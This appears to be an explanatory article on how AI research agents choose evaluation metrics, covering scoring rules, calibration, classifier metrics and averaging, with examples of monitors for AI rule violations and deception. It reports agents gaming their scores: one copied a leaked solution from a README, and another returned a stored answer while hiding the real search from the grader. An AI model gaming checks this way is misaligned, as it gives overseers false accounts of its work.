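# How well AI research assistants choose evaluation metrics, and how the choice can be taught and checked

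## What it means to choose a metric, and why AI agents now make the choice

An evaluation metric is a rule that turns a system's outputs on a set of cases into a number used to judge the system. Most empirical claims in machine learning depend on one, such as the claim that a new model beats an old one or that a training method helps. AI research agents are language models that use tools to plan and run experiments or data analyses and report the results. They now often choose the metric themselves, which people used to do, and they can choose badly in ways that someone skimming their report will not notice.

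In an invented example, a company has logs of 1,000 sessions in which an AI system worked on its code, and it knows that the system broke a rule in 20 of them. It wants an automatic monitor to flag such sessions and has two candidates. Monitor A flags 5 sessions, all of them real violations. Monitor B flags 58, of which 18 are real violations and 40 are false alarms. If the company measures accuracy, the share of sessions classified correctly, A wins with 98.5% (985 sessions) to B's 95.8% (958). If it measures recall, the share of real violations caught, B wins with 90% (18 of 20) to A's 25% (5 of 20). Both calculations are correct, but a monitor that never flagged anything would also beat B on accuracy, with 98.0%.

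An agent asked to find the better monitor could therefore run every step correctly, report accuracy, and recommend the monitor that misses three out of four violations.

### Selecting, scoring and aggregating

Both metrics in the example have a scoring rule, the part that gives a number to one prediction once the outcome is known. Here it is 1 for a correct classification and 0 for a wrong one. Both also have an aggregation rule, which combines scores over cases, tasks or runs into one result or ranking. Here it is the mean. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, add the choice of cases and write any evaluation of a model $m$ on a benchmark $Q$ (a collection of test items $q$) as

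$$\text{EVALUATE}(m, Q) = \underset{q \,\in\, \text{SELECT}(Q)}{\text{AGGREGATE}}\big(\text{SCORE}(m, q)\big)$$

If SELECT keeps every item, SCORE is 0 or 1 and AGGREGATE takes the mean, the result is plain accuracy.

Accuracy and recall use the same SCORE and the same AGGREGATE, so their disagreement about the monitors comes from SELECT. Accuracy keeps all 1,000 sessions, while recall keeps only the 20 with a violation. The selection can also depend on the system under test. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, keeps only the sessions that the monitor flagged, so A (100% precision) and B (31%) are scored on different sets of sessions.

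Hofmann and colleagues use the formula to change one part at a time. They leave the item scores at 0 and 1 and replace the mean with an estimate of ability taken from educational testing. Each item $j$ has a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, which is how sharply the chance of a right answer rises with ability. A model of ability $\theta$ answers correctly with probability

$$p = \text{logistic}\big(a_j(\theta - b_j)\big)$$

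where the logistic function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They fit the item values on the results of 102 language models, and a new model's score is then the $\theta$ that best explains its pattern of right and wrong answers. Two models with equally many right answers on the same items can get different scores, if one of them earned its points on items with higher discrimination. There is a practical reason to count low-discrimination items for less: many of them turned out to have wrong answer keys.

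The second change is in SELECT, which now gives each model the items most informative at its level. Tests on saved checkpoints of six models showed that the two changes solve different problems, so getting one decision right does not fix the others. The new aggregation made a model's rank on one benchmark a better predictor of its rank on another benchmark of the same ability, while the new selection reduced the jumps in the score from one checkpoint to the next.

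### Appropriate metrics and plausible ones

The formula covers bad metrics as well as good ones, so we also need a standard for judging them. An appropriate metric ranks the candidates as the research question requires, given the data at hand. A plausible metric is customary for the type of task and looks reasonable on a quick read, whether or not it is appropriate. For example, accuracy is a highly plausible metric for a yes-or-no classifier, but if it does not measure what the research question is about, using it is metric misalignment.

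Whether accuracy is misaligned for comparing the two monitors depends first on the decision the company has to make. Monitor A misses 15 violations. Monitor B misses 2 and raises 40 false alarms. B is better if 13 extra misses do more harm than 40 false alarms, which means one miss must be more than about 3.1 times as harmful as one false alarm. If a person glances at each flag and a miss could let sabotage through, the real ratio is surely far higher, and B is better. If every flag automatically stops an expensive training run and most violations are trivial, A may well be better. Accuracy gives misses and false alarms equal weight. Recall doesn't count false alarms at all, so a monitor that flagged every session would get a perfect score.

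The comparison also depends on the data. Suppose the company tests the same monitors on 1,000 sessions, 500 of which contain violations, and each monitor catches violations and raises false alarms at the same rates as before. A's accuracy is now 62.5% and B's is about 93%, so B wins on accuracy as well. Only the base rate, the share of cases in which the event of interest occurs, has changed. If the question changes, the comparison may not apply at all. A reviewer who wants to read sessions in order of suspicion needs a monitor that ranks them, and yes-or-no flags don't provide a ranking.

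Some choices of metric have one right answer. Once the company states what a miss and a false alarm cost, the better model is the one with the lower total cost, and a metric that reverses that ranking is wrong. Mathematics can also narrow the choice. Comparing stated probabilities requires a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes.

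Other choices have several defensible answers, as one agent's scores in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) show. The study tested eight combinations of model and supporting software on 100 research tasks. In one task, an agent had to recover hidden physical parameters in six problems. Its score on each problem was its improvement over a reference result, and the six scores were +0.93, +0.50, −2.38, +0.50, +0.79 and −12.1. The mean is −1.96, much worse than the reference, but the median is +0.50, and the agent beat the reference on four of the six problems.

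The benchmark specified the mean in advance, so the verdict within that task was clear. Someone setting up the same comparison from scratch could defend using the mean if one tool had to serve for all six problems, or counting wins if users could return to the reference method wherever the new one failed. Reporting only one of these, without saying that the other reverses the verdict, would be hard to defend. The difference between defensible and indefensible choices also matters when testing agents on their choice of metric, because a test that marks a defensible choice as an error measures whether the agent shares the preferences of whoever wrote the answer key.

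### Honest errors, gaming, leakage and selective reporting

An agent that reports accuracy for the two monitors because classifiers are usually scored on accuracy has made an honest mistake. It did the work and stated the metric openly, but accuracy doesn't measure what the company asked about.

Metric gaming is raising a metric without doing the work it stands for. A better metric would not have prevented it in either of the following cases. One agent studied by Fei and colleagues had to learn from training examples how to solve differential equations. The task's README file gave the exact solution to one of them, sin(πx). The agent submitted that formula without ever reading the training data, and its error was near zero. Another agent had to search for the best configuration of a quantum error-correcting code. It submitted a program that returned a stored answer by default and ran the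 search only under a setting the grader never switched on.

Data leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the training or tuning of a model. An agent leaks data if it fills in missing values with averages computed over the training and test cases together, and it probably won't detect the leak.

Post-hoc selection is choosing what to report after seeing which result looks best. For example, an agent might compute five metrics and report the one on which its method wins. If two methods are equally good and the five metrics are independent, the chance that at least one metric favors the new method is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%. Metrics computed on the same data are usually correlated, so the real chance is lower, though still well above 50%.

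These failures can look identical in the final report. An agent may report accuracy by default, or because it tried recall first and got an unfavorable result. The difference shows up only in the trace log, the step-by-step record of what the agent did.

Published categories do not always make this distinction either. Fei and colleagues found metric misalignment, which they describe as substituting a metric the agent can hit for the one the task requires, in about two thirds of their 800 runs. They classify it as a failure of scientific integrity. That description assumes something close to a motive, but in some of those runs the agent may simply have misread the task. The same study contains a clear case of honest misjudgment. The agent with the −12.1 result had correctly identified that problem as the one lowering its mean. After one failed attempt on it, the agent spent its remaining effort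 on a problem it had already won, and the mean rose by 0.07.

The two problems need different remedies. Pointing out the base rate may help an agent that overlooked it choose better, but more instruction about metrics does little for an agent that games its score. Fei and colleagues argue that adding a score only creates a new target. They want a check from outside the run on whether the method supports the conclusion.

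### Why a model might reach for the customary metric

A capable model may settle for a plausible metric because it has learned from papers, tutorials and code in which each type of task comes with its usual metric: accuracy for classification, mean squared error for predicting quantities, and BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference text, for translation. A request to compare two classifiers therefore makes "accuracy" a likely next step. To choose differently, the model has to override that pattern because of a fact that appears only once, in the task at hand: only 20 sessions in 1,000 contain a violation.

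Language models may make things worse because they can write a fluent justification for nearly any metric. A person who cannot say why a metric fits will sometimes notice the problem while trying to write the reason down. Asking a model for a reason may therefore filter out very few poor choices.

If the hypothesis is right, errors should cluster where the customary metric doesn't fit the question, and renaming the problem should change the agent's choice even though the data and the consequences of errors stay the same. If the agent instead prefers whichever metric makes its own method look good, it should drop the customary metric as soon as that metric makes the method look bad. If the agent never looked at the data, it should choose better when someone shows it the base rate.

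### How much research agents now do

All this matters more now that agents design evaluations as well as run them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish the research tasks that staff give them. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents working without human intervention completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over those months, so part of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, but this figure measures activity, not quality.

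*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents did well on those checks but had a 75% failure rate on complex coding for inference software, which runs a finished model. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed also criticized the agents' research judgment, which choosing a metric requires.

Companies still keep the largest decisions for people. OpenAI's earlier post *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) reports that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote, and that people judged which ideas and results to pursue. But the post also lists writing evaluations among the ordinary steps of research, along with building infrastructure and catching bugs. An agent can easily end up choosing the metric while writing an evaluation script, and people then judge the results by the numbers the script produces.

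Other developers describe a similar division of labor. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open language model, rates the AI tools used in its development on a five-level scale of autonomy, with experimentation and monitoring at level 4 and the design of architectures and learning algorithms at level 2. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Anthropic, the company's model Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise and approve. The Rundown AI adds that the index relies partly on Claude's own ratings. *Handoff* also cites an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and people did little beyond setting the direction.

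Agents that design an experiment usually also decide what it measures, and the tasks that Fei and colleagues built required them to. Each agent saw only what earlier work had established and left unresolved, and in 70 of the 100 tasks it had no target number, so it had to work out what would count as a good result.

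## Scoring predictions: what the mathematics settles

Mathematics can show that some metrics are wrong for a task before anyone has decided how much each kind of error matters. The clearest cases involve forecasts that state a probability, such as a model's estimate that a training run has a 70% chance of failing. Once the run has finished or failed, a scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a number.

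### Why the Brier score is proper and absolute error is not

Let $p$ be the stated probability of an event, and let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is $(p-y)^2$. The log score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which is $-\ln p$ if the event happens and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it doesn't. Lower is better for both, though some authors flip the sign. With more than two possible outcomes, the Brier score can either sum the squared errors over the classes or average them. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) points out that the sum is larger by a factor equal to the number of classes, so two papers can report Brier scores that differ threefold for identical three-class forecasts.

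Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a proper scoring rule strictly proper if honesty is the only best report, so that a forecaster who believes $q$ expects a worse score from stating anything else. For the Brier score, the event happens with probability $q$ and costs $(1-p)^2$, and otherwise the forecast costs $p^2$:

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = p^2 - 2pq + q = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

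The forecaster cannot change $q(1-q)$, which comes from the uncertainty of the event. The other term, $(p-q)^2$, is zero only if $p = q$, so the Brier score is strictly proper. Hoessly (2025) notes in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that a report that is off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the expected score, whatever the true probability.

The log score passes the same test. Its expected value is $-q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$, and setting the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero again gives $p = q$.

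Absolute error, $|p-y|$, fails it. Its expected value is $q(1-p) + (1-q)p = q + (1-2q)p$, a straight line in $p$, so the best report is always at one end: 1 if the event is more likely than not and 0 if it is less likely. With a true probability of 0.7, the expected scores are:

| Reported probability | Brier score | Log score | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 (honest) | **0.21** | **0.61** | 0.42 |
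| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | **0.30** |

An agent that compares two forecasting models by mean absolute error will therefore tend to pick a model that claims certainty over one that states the right probability. With rare events, this favors understating the risk. If each session has a 2% chance of a violation, reporting zero every time gets the best expected score. The outcome is always 0 or 1 and the right forecast is usually in between, so the distance between them is a poor measure of a forecast, even though it looks reasonable. Scoring a forecaster by the probability it assigned to what happened is a related mistake. For yes-or-no events, that score equals 1 minus the absolute error. Gneiting and Raftery show that the same kind of score is also improper for forecasts of continuous quantities, where it encourages forecasters to put too much probability on the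 most likely values.

Accuracy is a proper scoring rule by Gneiting and Raftery's definition, but not a strictly proper one, provided that a forecast above 0.5 counts as a "yes". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), however, says without qualification that it is not proper. If the true probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives the highest expected accuracy, but so does reporting 0.51 or 0.99. Accuracy therefore can't distinguish honest probabilities from badly exaggerated ones, which makes it a poor way to compare models whose probabilities someone will use.

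### Confident mistakes

The Brier and log scores have the same ideal forecast, but they can rank two imperfect forecasters differently. They differ most on confident mistakes. If a model gives an event a 99% chance and it doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.98 and the log score is 4.6. At 99.9% they are about 1.0 and 6.9. At 100% the Brier score reaches its maximum of 1 and the log score is infinite, so under the log score one such mistake outweighs any number of good forecasts. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) compares this to a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and can no longer play.

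An evaluation script may replace a probability of zero with a tiny number to keep the average finite. When an outcome that was given zero probability occurs, the penalty is then 13.8 if the number is $10^{-6}$ and 34.5 if it is $10^{-15}$. If one of the models being compared often reports zeros or ones, the choice of number can determine which model wins.

With more than two outcomes, the log and Brier scores can rank forecasters differently even when nobody is overconfident about the result. In MacKay's example, two people forecast a football match that Brazil goes on to win. One gave 50% to a win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss, and the other gave 55%, 45% and 0%. The second forecaster has the better log score because they gave the win a higher probability. The first has the slightly better Brier score (0.19 to 0.20, with the sum of squares halved) because the Brier score also depends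 on how a forecast divides probability among the outcomes that did not occur. MacKay finds this "rather unfair", though the objection doesn't apply when there are only two outcomes.

Choosing between the two scores means choosing which decisions matter. Suppose a person acts on a forecast whenever it exceeds a threshold $c$, where a false alarm causes a loss of $c$ and a miss causes a loss of $1-c$. At $c = 0.5$ the two errors are equally bad, and at $c = 0.01$ a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, use an old result to show that both scores are averages of the loss from such decisions over all thresholds. Up to a constant factor, the Brier score gives every threshold the same weight, while the log score uses the weight $1/(c(1-c))$, which is 4 at $c = 0.5$ and about 101 at $c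 = 0.01$. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses these weights to explain why the two scores can rank methods for combining forecasts differently. The log score suits settings where people act on very small probabilities of something serious.

A proper score can still reward the wrong behavior when it is only part of what someone optimizes. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) considers training a language model to answer questions and state its confidence, with a reward for a correct answer plus a proper score for the confidence. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states that probability as its confidence, the expected reward with the Brier score is $p^2$, so an answer that is more likely to be right always has a higher expected reward. With the log score, the expected reward is $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which falls at first as $p$ rises and is about −0.07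 at $p = 0.6$. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0, so the model would do better on average by giving that than by giving an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

Prizes can have a similar effect. Near the end of a prediction tournament in MacKay's department, MacKay was leading and submitted more cautious probabilities than the calculated ones to protect the lead. The score was proper, but the chance of finishing first was not a linear function of it. Bonuses for passing a threshold have the same problem, as do most skill scores, which rescale a forecaster's result against a reference forecast. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper, although for the Brier version the gain from dishonesty shrinks as the number of forecasts grows.

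### When to check calibration separately

A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other stated probability. A good Brier score doesn't guarantee this, because the score also depends on how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. MacKay sets out the standard decomposition for forecasts that fall into groups. Written so that lower is better, it is

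$$\text{Brier} = f(1-f) \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_k N_k (f_k - f)^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_k N_k (p_k - f_k)^2$$

where $f$ is the overall share of events among $N$ cases, and group $k$ has $N_k$ cases, a stated probability $p_k$ and an actual share $f_k$. The middle term, resolution, is the credit for separating the groups. The last term, reliability, is the penalty for poor calibration.

Suppose half of all runs fail. One model predicts a 50% chance of failure for every run, which is perfectly calibrated but useless, and its Brier score is 0.25. Another divides the runs into two equal groups, in which 90% and 10% fail, but predicts 70% and 30%. Its score is 0.25 − 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.13. The second model is much better overall, but anyone using its predictions to plan for failures in the risky group would expect 70 per hundred runs and get 90.

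A proper score on the same cases is enough to compare overall forecast quality, but calibration needs its own check when someone will use the probabilities themselves, for example to set a threshold or plan a budget, or when the main metric depends only on how a model ranks the cases. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumor is malignant. In a test on 894 patients, the malignant tumor had the higher estimate in 91% of pairs of one malignant and one benign tumor, yet there were 23% more cancers than the estimates implied. Dividing every estimate by 100 would not have changed the 91%, but it would have made the model dangerous.

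Van Calster and colleagues recommend plotting stated probabilities against observed frequencies, with confidence intervals. Expected calibration error, the usual single-number summary, depends on how the analyst groups the cases and doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low. When they recalibrated the ADNEX model, every strictly proper measure improved. All but one of the improper summary measures of yes-or-no classification got markedly worse, so an agent tuning the model on any of the measures that worsened would have rejected a real improvement.

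### One number for an uncertain quantity

Many models predict a quantity, such as how many hours a job will take, as a single number instead of a distribution. The right metric for these models depends on which summary of the distribution that number is meant to be.

Suppose a job is equally likely to take 1, 1, 1, 1 or 11 hours. The mean is 3 and the median is 1. The average errors of the two forecasts are:

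| Forecast | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (median) | 20 | **2.0** | **18%** |
| 3 (mean) | **16** | 3.2 | 175% |

The expected squared error of a forecast $x$ is $(x - \text{mean})^2$ plus the variance, so the mean minimizes it. With absolute error, raising the forecast slightly adds to the error for every outcome below it and subtracts the same amount for every outcome above it. These effects balance at the median, which therefore minimizes the expected absolute error. Neither is better in general. Someone booking computer time for a hundred such jobs needs about 300 hours and wants the mean, while someone who wants to know how long a typical job takes needs the median.

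Percentage error, $|x-y|/y$, is absolute error with each outcome weighted by $1/y$, so small outcomes count most. The forecast with the lowest average percentage error is the median after that reweighting, which tends to be too low. If the five outcomes are 1, 1, 4, 4 and 4, the mean is 2.8 and the ordinary median is 4, but the best forecast by percentage error is 1, with an average error of 45% against 120% for a forecast of 4. The error cannot exceed 100% when a forecast is too low, but has no limit when it is too high.

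In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price to test how this affects comparisons. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the prices and forecast the true mean each day. An "optimist" always forecast 5 and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05.

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error (as a ratio) | Error relative to forecast |
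|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | **5.07** | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | **0.87** |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | **0.96** | **14,000** | 19.24 |

The only forecaster with any skill wins on one of the four metrics. A forecaster with the same knowledge who reported the median instead had an absolute error of 0.86, well below the pessimist's, so the statistician's forecasts weren't at fault. Gneiting concludes that evaluators should either announce the scoring function in advance or ask for a specific summary and score it with a consistent function, which is one that gives the requested summary the best expected score. An agent that fits a model with squared error and compares it with others on absolute error violates this rule, though each step looks normal by itself.

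Huber loss, a compromise between squared and absolute error, is squared for small errors and linear for large ones. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) works out which summary of the outcomes minimizes it on average. For the outcomes 1, 1, 1, 1 and 11, with the switch from squared to linear at an error of 1, the best forecast is 1.25, which is neither the mean (3) nor the median (1).

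Some summaries have no consistent scoring function. Gneiting shows this for conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. Variance has none on its own either, but *Comparative evaluation of point process forecasts* (2021) explains that a scoring function can assess it jointly with the mean. The mean, by contrast, has an infinite family of consistent scoring functions, of which squared error is the best known. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) studies such families and the forecast rankings they produce. Every function in the mean's family gives the true mean the best expected score, but different functions can rank two wrong forecasts differently.

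### A detector for rare events

Classifiers that output only yes or no need different metrics. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts of an AI system's work contain deception. A detector flags 80 of these (true positives, TP) and misses 20 (false negatives, FN). It also wrongly flags 200 of the other transcripts (false positives, FP) and correctly leaves 9,700 unflagged (true negatives, TN). The last column of the table is for a detector that never flags anything.

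| Metric | Formula | Detector | Flag nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 97.8% | 99.0% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 28.6% | undefined |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 80.0% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | average of recall and TN / (TN + FP) | 89.0% | 50.0% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.42 | 0 |
| Matthews correlation | (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)) | 0.47 | undefined, usually set to 0 |

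F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation between the detector's flags and the truth. It is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0 for a random one.

As with the two monitors, doing nothing scores higher on accuracy. Every other metric defined for both options ranks the detector higher, but that doesn't make those metrics right. F1 ignores true negatives, and its value depends on which class counts as positive. If the detector's job were to identify honest transcripts, the same 10,000 decisions would have an F1 of 0.99 instead of 0.42. Van Calster and colleagues judged 32 measures by two criteria: whether the correct probabilities get the best expected value, and whether the measure either captures only statistical performance or properly accounts for the consequences of errors. F1 was the only one that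 failed both.

Precision also depends heavily on the base rate. If half the transcripts were deceptive and the detector's true and false positive rates stayed the same, its precision would be 97.5%, while its recall and balanced accuracy would not change. Precision measured on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms reviewers will face in practice.

### The dispute over ROC and precision-recall area

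Most detectors produce a suspicion score, and users choose the threshold above which to flag a transcript. Two curves describe performance over all thresholds. The ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic) plots recall against the false positive rate, the share of honest transcripts that the detector flags. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and the area under it is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Random scores have an ROC area of 0.5 at any base rate, but a precision-recall area equal to the base rate, which here is 0.01.

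Many researchers believe that precision-recall area is a better metric than ROC area when positives are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier's influential paper, *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (2015), argued that readers of ROC plots misjudge what a low false positive rate means. For example, the detector above has a false positive rate of 2%, which sounds excellent, but more than two thirds of its flags are wrong. The advice remains common. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025), on predicting missing network connections, found that the two metrics ranked methods differently on imbalanced data and recommended precision-recall area. *VAE-Inf* (2026) cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for the same preference. *Plan First, Judge Later, Run Better* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for finding industrial anomalies, also calls precision-recall area particularly informative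 for imbalanced data.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, used simulations to answer the charge that ROC area is misleadingly high for rare events. They gave three classifiers of different skill 10,000 cases each and varied the ratio of positives to negatives from 1:1 to 1:99, repeating each setup 1,000 times. Each classifier's typical ROC area stayed the same, while its precision-recall area changed drastically. Rarity therefore doesn't inflate ROC area, but this doesn't settle which area to use when choosing between two models on one dataset.

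McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, address that question directly. If $t$ is the score of a randomly chosen positive case, $\text{FPR}(t)$ is the false positive rate at that threshold and $\pi$ is the base rate, they show that

$$\text{ROC area} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big]$$

$$\text{Precision-recall area} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score} > t)}\right]$$

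The only difference between ROC area and precision-recall area that depends on the model is that precision-recall area involves dividing by the share of cases scoring above $t$. That share is small near the top of the ranking, so false positives there count much more. Correcting a wrongly ordered pair of neighbors raises ROC area by the same amount wherever the pair is, but raises precision-recall area more when the pair is near the top.

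Suppose two of ten transcripts are deceptive. One detector ranks the deceptive ones first and sixth, and another ranks them third and fourth. Both have an ROC area of 0.75. Average precision, the usual estimate of precision-recall area, is 0.67 for the first detector and 0.42 for the second. The first detector is better for a reviewer who has time to read only one transcript, but the second is better for a reviewer who has to find both deceptive ones, because it requires reading four transcripts instead of six.

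The right metric therefore depends on how the ranking will be used, not only on how rare the positives are. McDermott and colleagues recommend precision-recall area when false positives are the worse error and only the top candidates matter, as in choosing molecules for costly laboratory tests. They recommend ROC area when misses are worse or when nobody knows how harmful each error is. When misses are worse, ROC area is the better of the two but still imperfect, because it gives no extra weight to the low-scoring positives that a detector is most likely to miss.

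They also warn against using the area under the precision-recall curve when the data mix groups with different base rates. In their simulations with base rates of 5% and 1%, optimizing it mostly improved performance on the group with more positives. On four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates and clearer where the rates differed more.

The disagreement over ROC area and precision-recall area is narrower than the literature suggests, because it concerns only imperfect models. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) proves that the ideal score, the ratio of how likely a case is under each class, has the lowest false positive rate at every level of recall and the highest precision-recall area. It therefore has the highest ROC area too. *Resolving power* (2023) adds that the two areas favor the same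 model whenever one model's curve lies above the other's throughout, and that estimates of the precision-recall curve are imprecise when the sample is small and positives are rare.

For people who care about the top of the ranking, Richardson and colleagues also suggest measuring the ROC area only up to a maximum false positive rate, such as 10%. In the transcript example, 10% would still allow 990 false alarms, so a team that can review only a few hundred transcripts would need a much lower limit. Van Calster and colleagues object that such cutoffs are not based on the consequences of decisions.

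The claim that precision-recall area is generally better for rare events is wrong, but it is plausible and has spread by repetition. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that make the claim. Of these, 167 cite nothing for it, and 135 cite only papers that don't make it. ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot also repeated the claim.

### The relative cost of errors

Theory can't determine how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. Suppose a more cautious detector catches only 50 of the 100 deceptive transcripts but raises just 10 false alarms. It scores higher than the first detector on accuracy (99.4%), precision (83%), F1 (0.63) and Matthews correlation (0.64), but lower on recall (50%) and balanced accuracy (75%). Counting the metrics on which each detector scores higher doesn't show which is better, because the metrics weight the two errors differently. Accuracy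 weights them equally, whereas balanced accuracy on these data treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, because there are 99 honest transcripts for every deceptive one.

Let a miss be $m$ times as bad as a false alarm. By the same calculation as for the monitors, the first detector is better if $m$ is above about 6.3. Flagging nothing is best if $m$ is below 0.2, and flagging everything is best if $m$ is above 485.

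If a detector outputs calibrated probabilities, the same ratio determines the threshold. Flores and colleagues show that when a miss is $m$ times as bad as a false alarm, users should flag a transcript if its probability of deception exceeds $1/(1+m)$. With $m = 9$, the threshold is 10%.

Often people can give only a range of thresholds. Medical statisticians have criticized the ordinary Brier score because it then averages over many thresholds that no one would use. Flores and colleagues respond with versions of the Brier and log scores that average only over a plausible interval. Clinicians from several countries gave Van Calster and colleagues thresholds for advanced ovarian surgery from 5% to 40%, or values of $m$ from 19 down to 1.5. ADNEX did better than operating on everyone or on no one over that whole range, so the clinicians didn't have to agree on a single threshold. For the two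 deception detectors, the same range would include the break-even point of $m = 6.3$, so someone would have to decide how bad a miss is before an agent could say which detector is better.

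## Combining scores: averages, rankings and selection

Even when a script scores every case correctly, combining the scores can make a comparison between systems misleading. The average can favor either of two systems depending on how it weights the cases, and the highest-scoring of several equally good variants will look better than it is.

### Averages of ratios

Suppose system X takes 10 seconds on one task and 40 on another, while system Y takes 20 seconds on each. With X as the baseline, Y's relative times are 2.0 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so Y looks 25% slower. With Y as the baseline, X's relative times are 0.5 and 2.0, which also average 1.25, so X looks 25% slower.

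Each statement is true of a particular workload. Averaging the ratios to X is the same as comparing total times on a workload where X spends equal time on both tasks. That workload has four runs of the first task, which take X 40 seconds, and one run of the second, which also takes X 40 seconds. X needs 80 seconds in total and Y needs 100. Averaging the ratios to Y is the same as comparing total times on one run of each task, where X needs 50 seconds and Y needs 40. Someone who chooses a baseline is therefore also choosing a workload, probably without noticing.

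*How not to lie with statistics* (Fleming and Wallace, 1986) recommends the geometric mean for results relative to a baseline, which is the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ ratios. In this example, it is √(2 × 0.5) = 1 with either baseline, so X and Y tie. The choice of baseline doesn't affect the comparison because the geometric mean of the ratios equals the ratio of the two systems' geometric means.

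Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong", because it doesn't track the time a computer takes to finish its work. In Smith's example, three computers run two programs of 100 million operations each, with speeds given in millions of operations per second.

| Computer | Times (seconds) | Total time | Arithmetic mean speed | Geometric mean speed | Harmonic mean speed |
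|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1,000 | 1,001 | **50.1** | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 10 and 100 | 110 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 20 and 20 | **40** | 5.0 | **5.0** | **5.0** |

By arithmetic mean speed, computer 1 is ten times as fast as computer 3, yet it takes 25 times as long to finish. The harmonic mean always ranks computers in the same order as total time, since it equals total operations divided by total time. Smith advises adding up the times first and dividing by a baseline afterwards.

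Total time is the right measure for someone who knows the workload and has to wait for it, as long as the total weights each task by how often it runs. X beats Y if the first task runs more than twice as often as the second. The geometric mean measures the factor by which two systems typically differ across tasks. Smith would not use it for times or speeds, which seems too strict when nobody knows the workload. Adding up raw results also makes no sense when one task is measured in seconds and another in error rates. But an agent that averages "percent improvement over the baseline" across several datasets has chosen a set of weights, and should be able to explain why they fit.

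### Forecasters who answered different questions

Two forecasters can each answer 100 questions and still not be comparable. Here are their average Brier scores (lower is better):

| Forecaster | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 (90 questions) | 0.24 (10 questions) | **0.078** |
| B | **0.04** (10 questions) | **0.20** (90 questions) | 0.184 |

B does better than A on both easy and hard questions, but A's overall average is more than twice as high because B answered mostly hard questions. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

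Forecasters who choose their own questions can improve their average score by skipping the more uncertain ones. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that someone with an average Brier score of $p(1-p)$ should skip any question whose true probability is between $p$ and $1-p$, even if they know that probability exactly. For example, a forecaster with an average of 0.09 should skip every question with a true probability between 10% and 90%.

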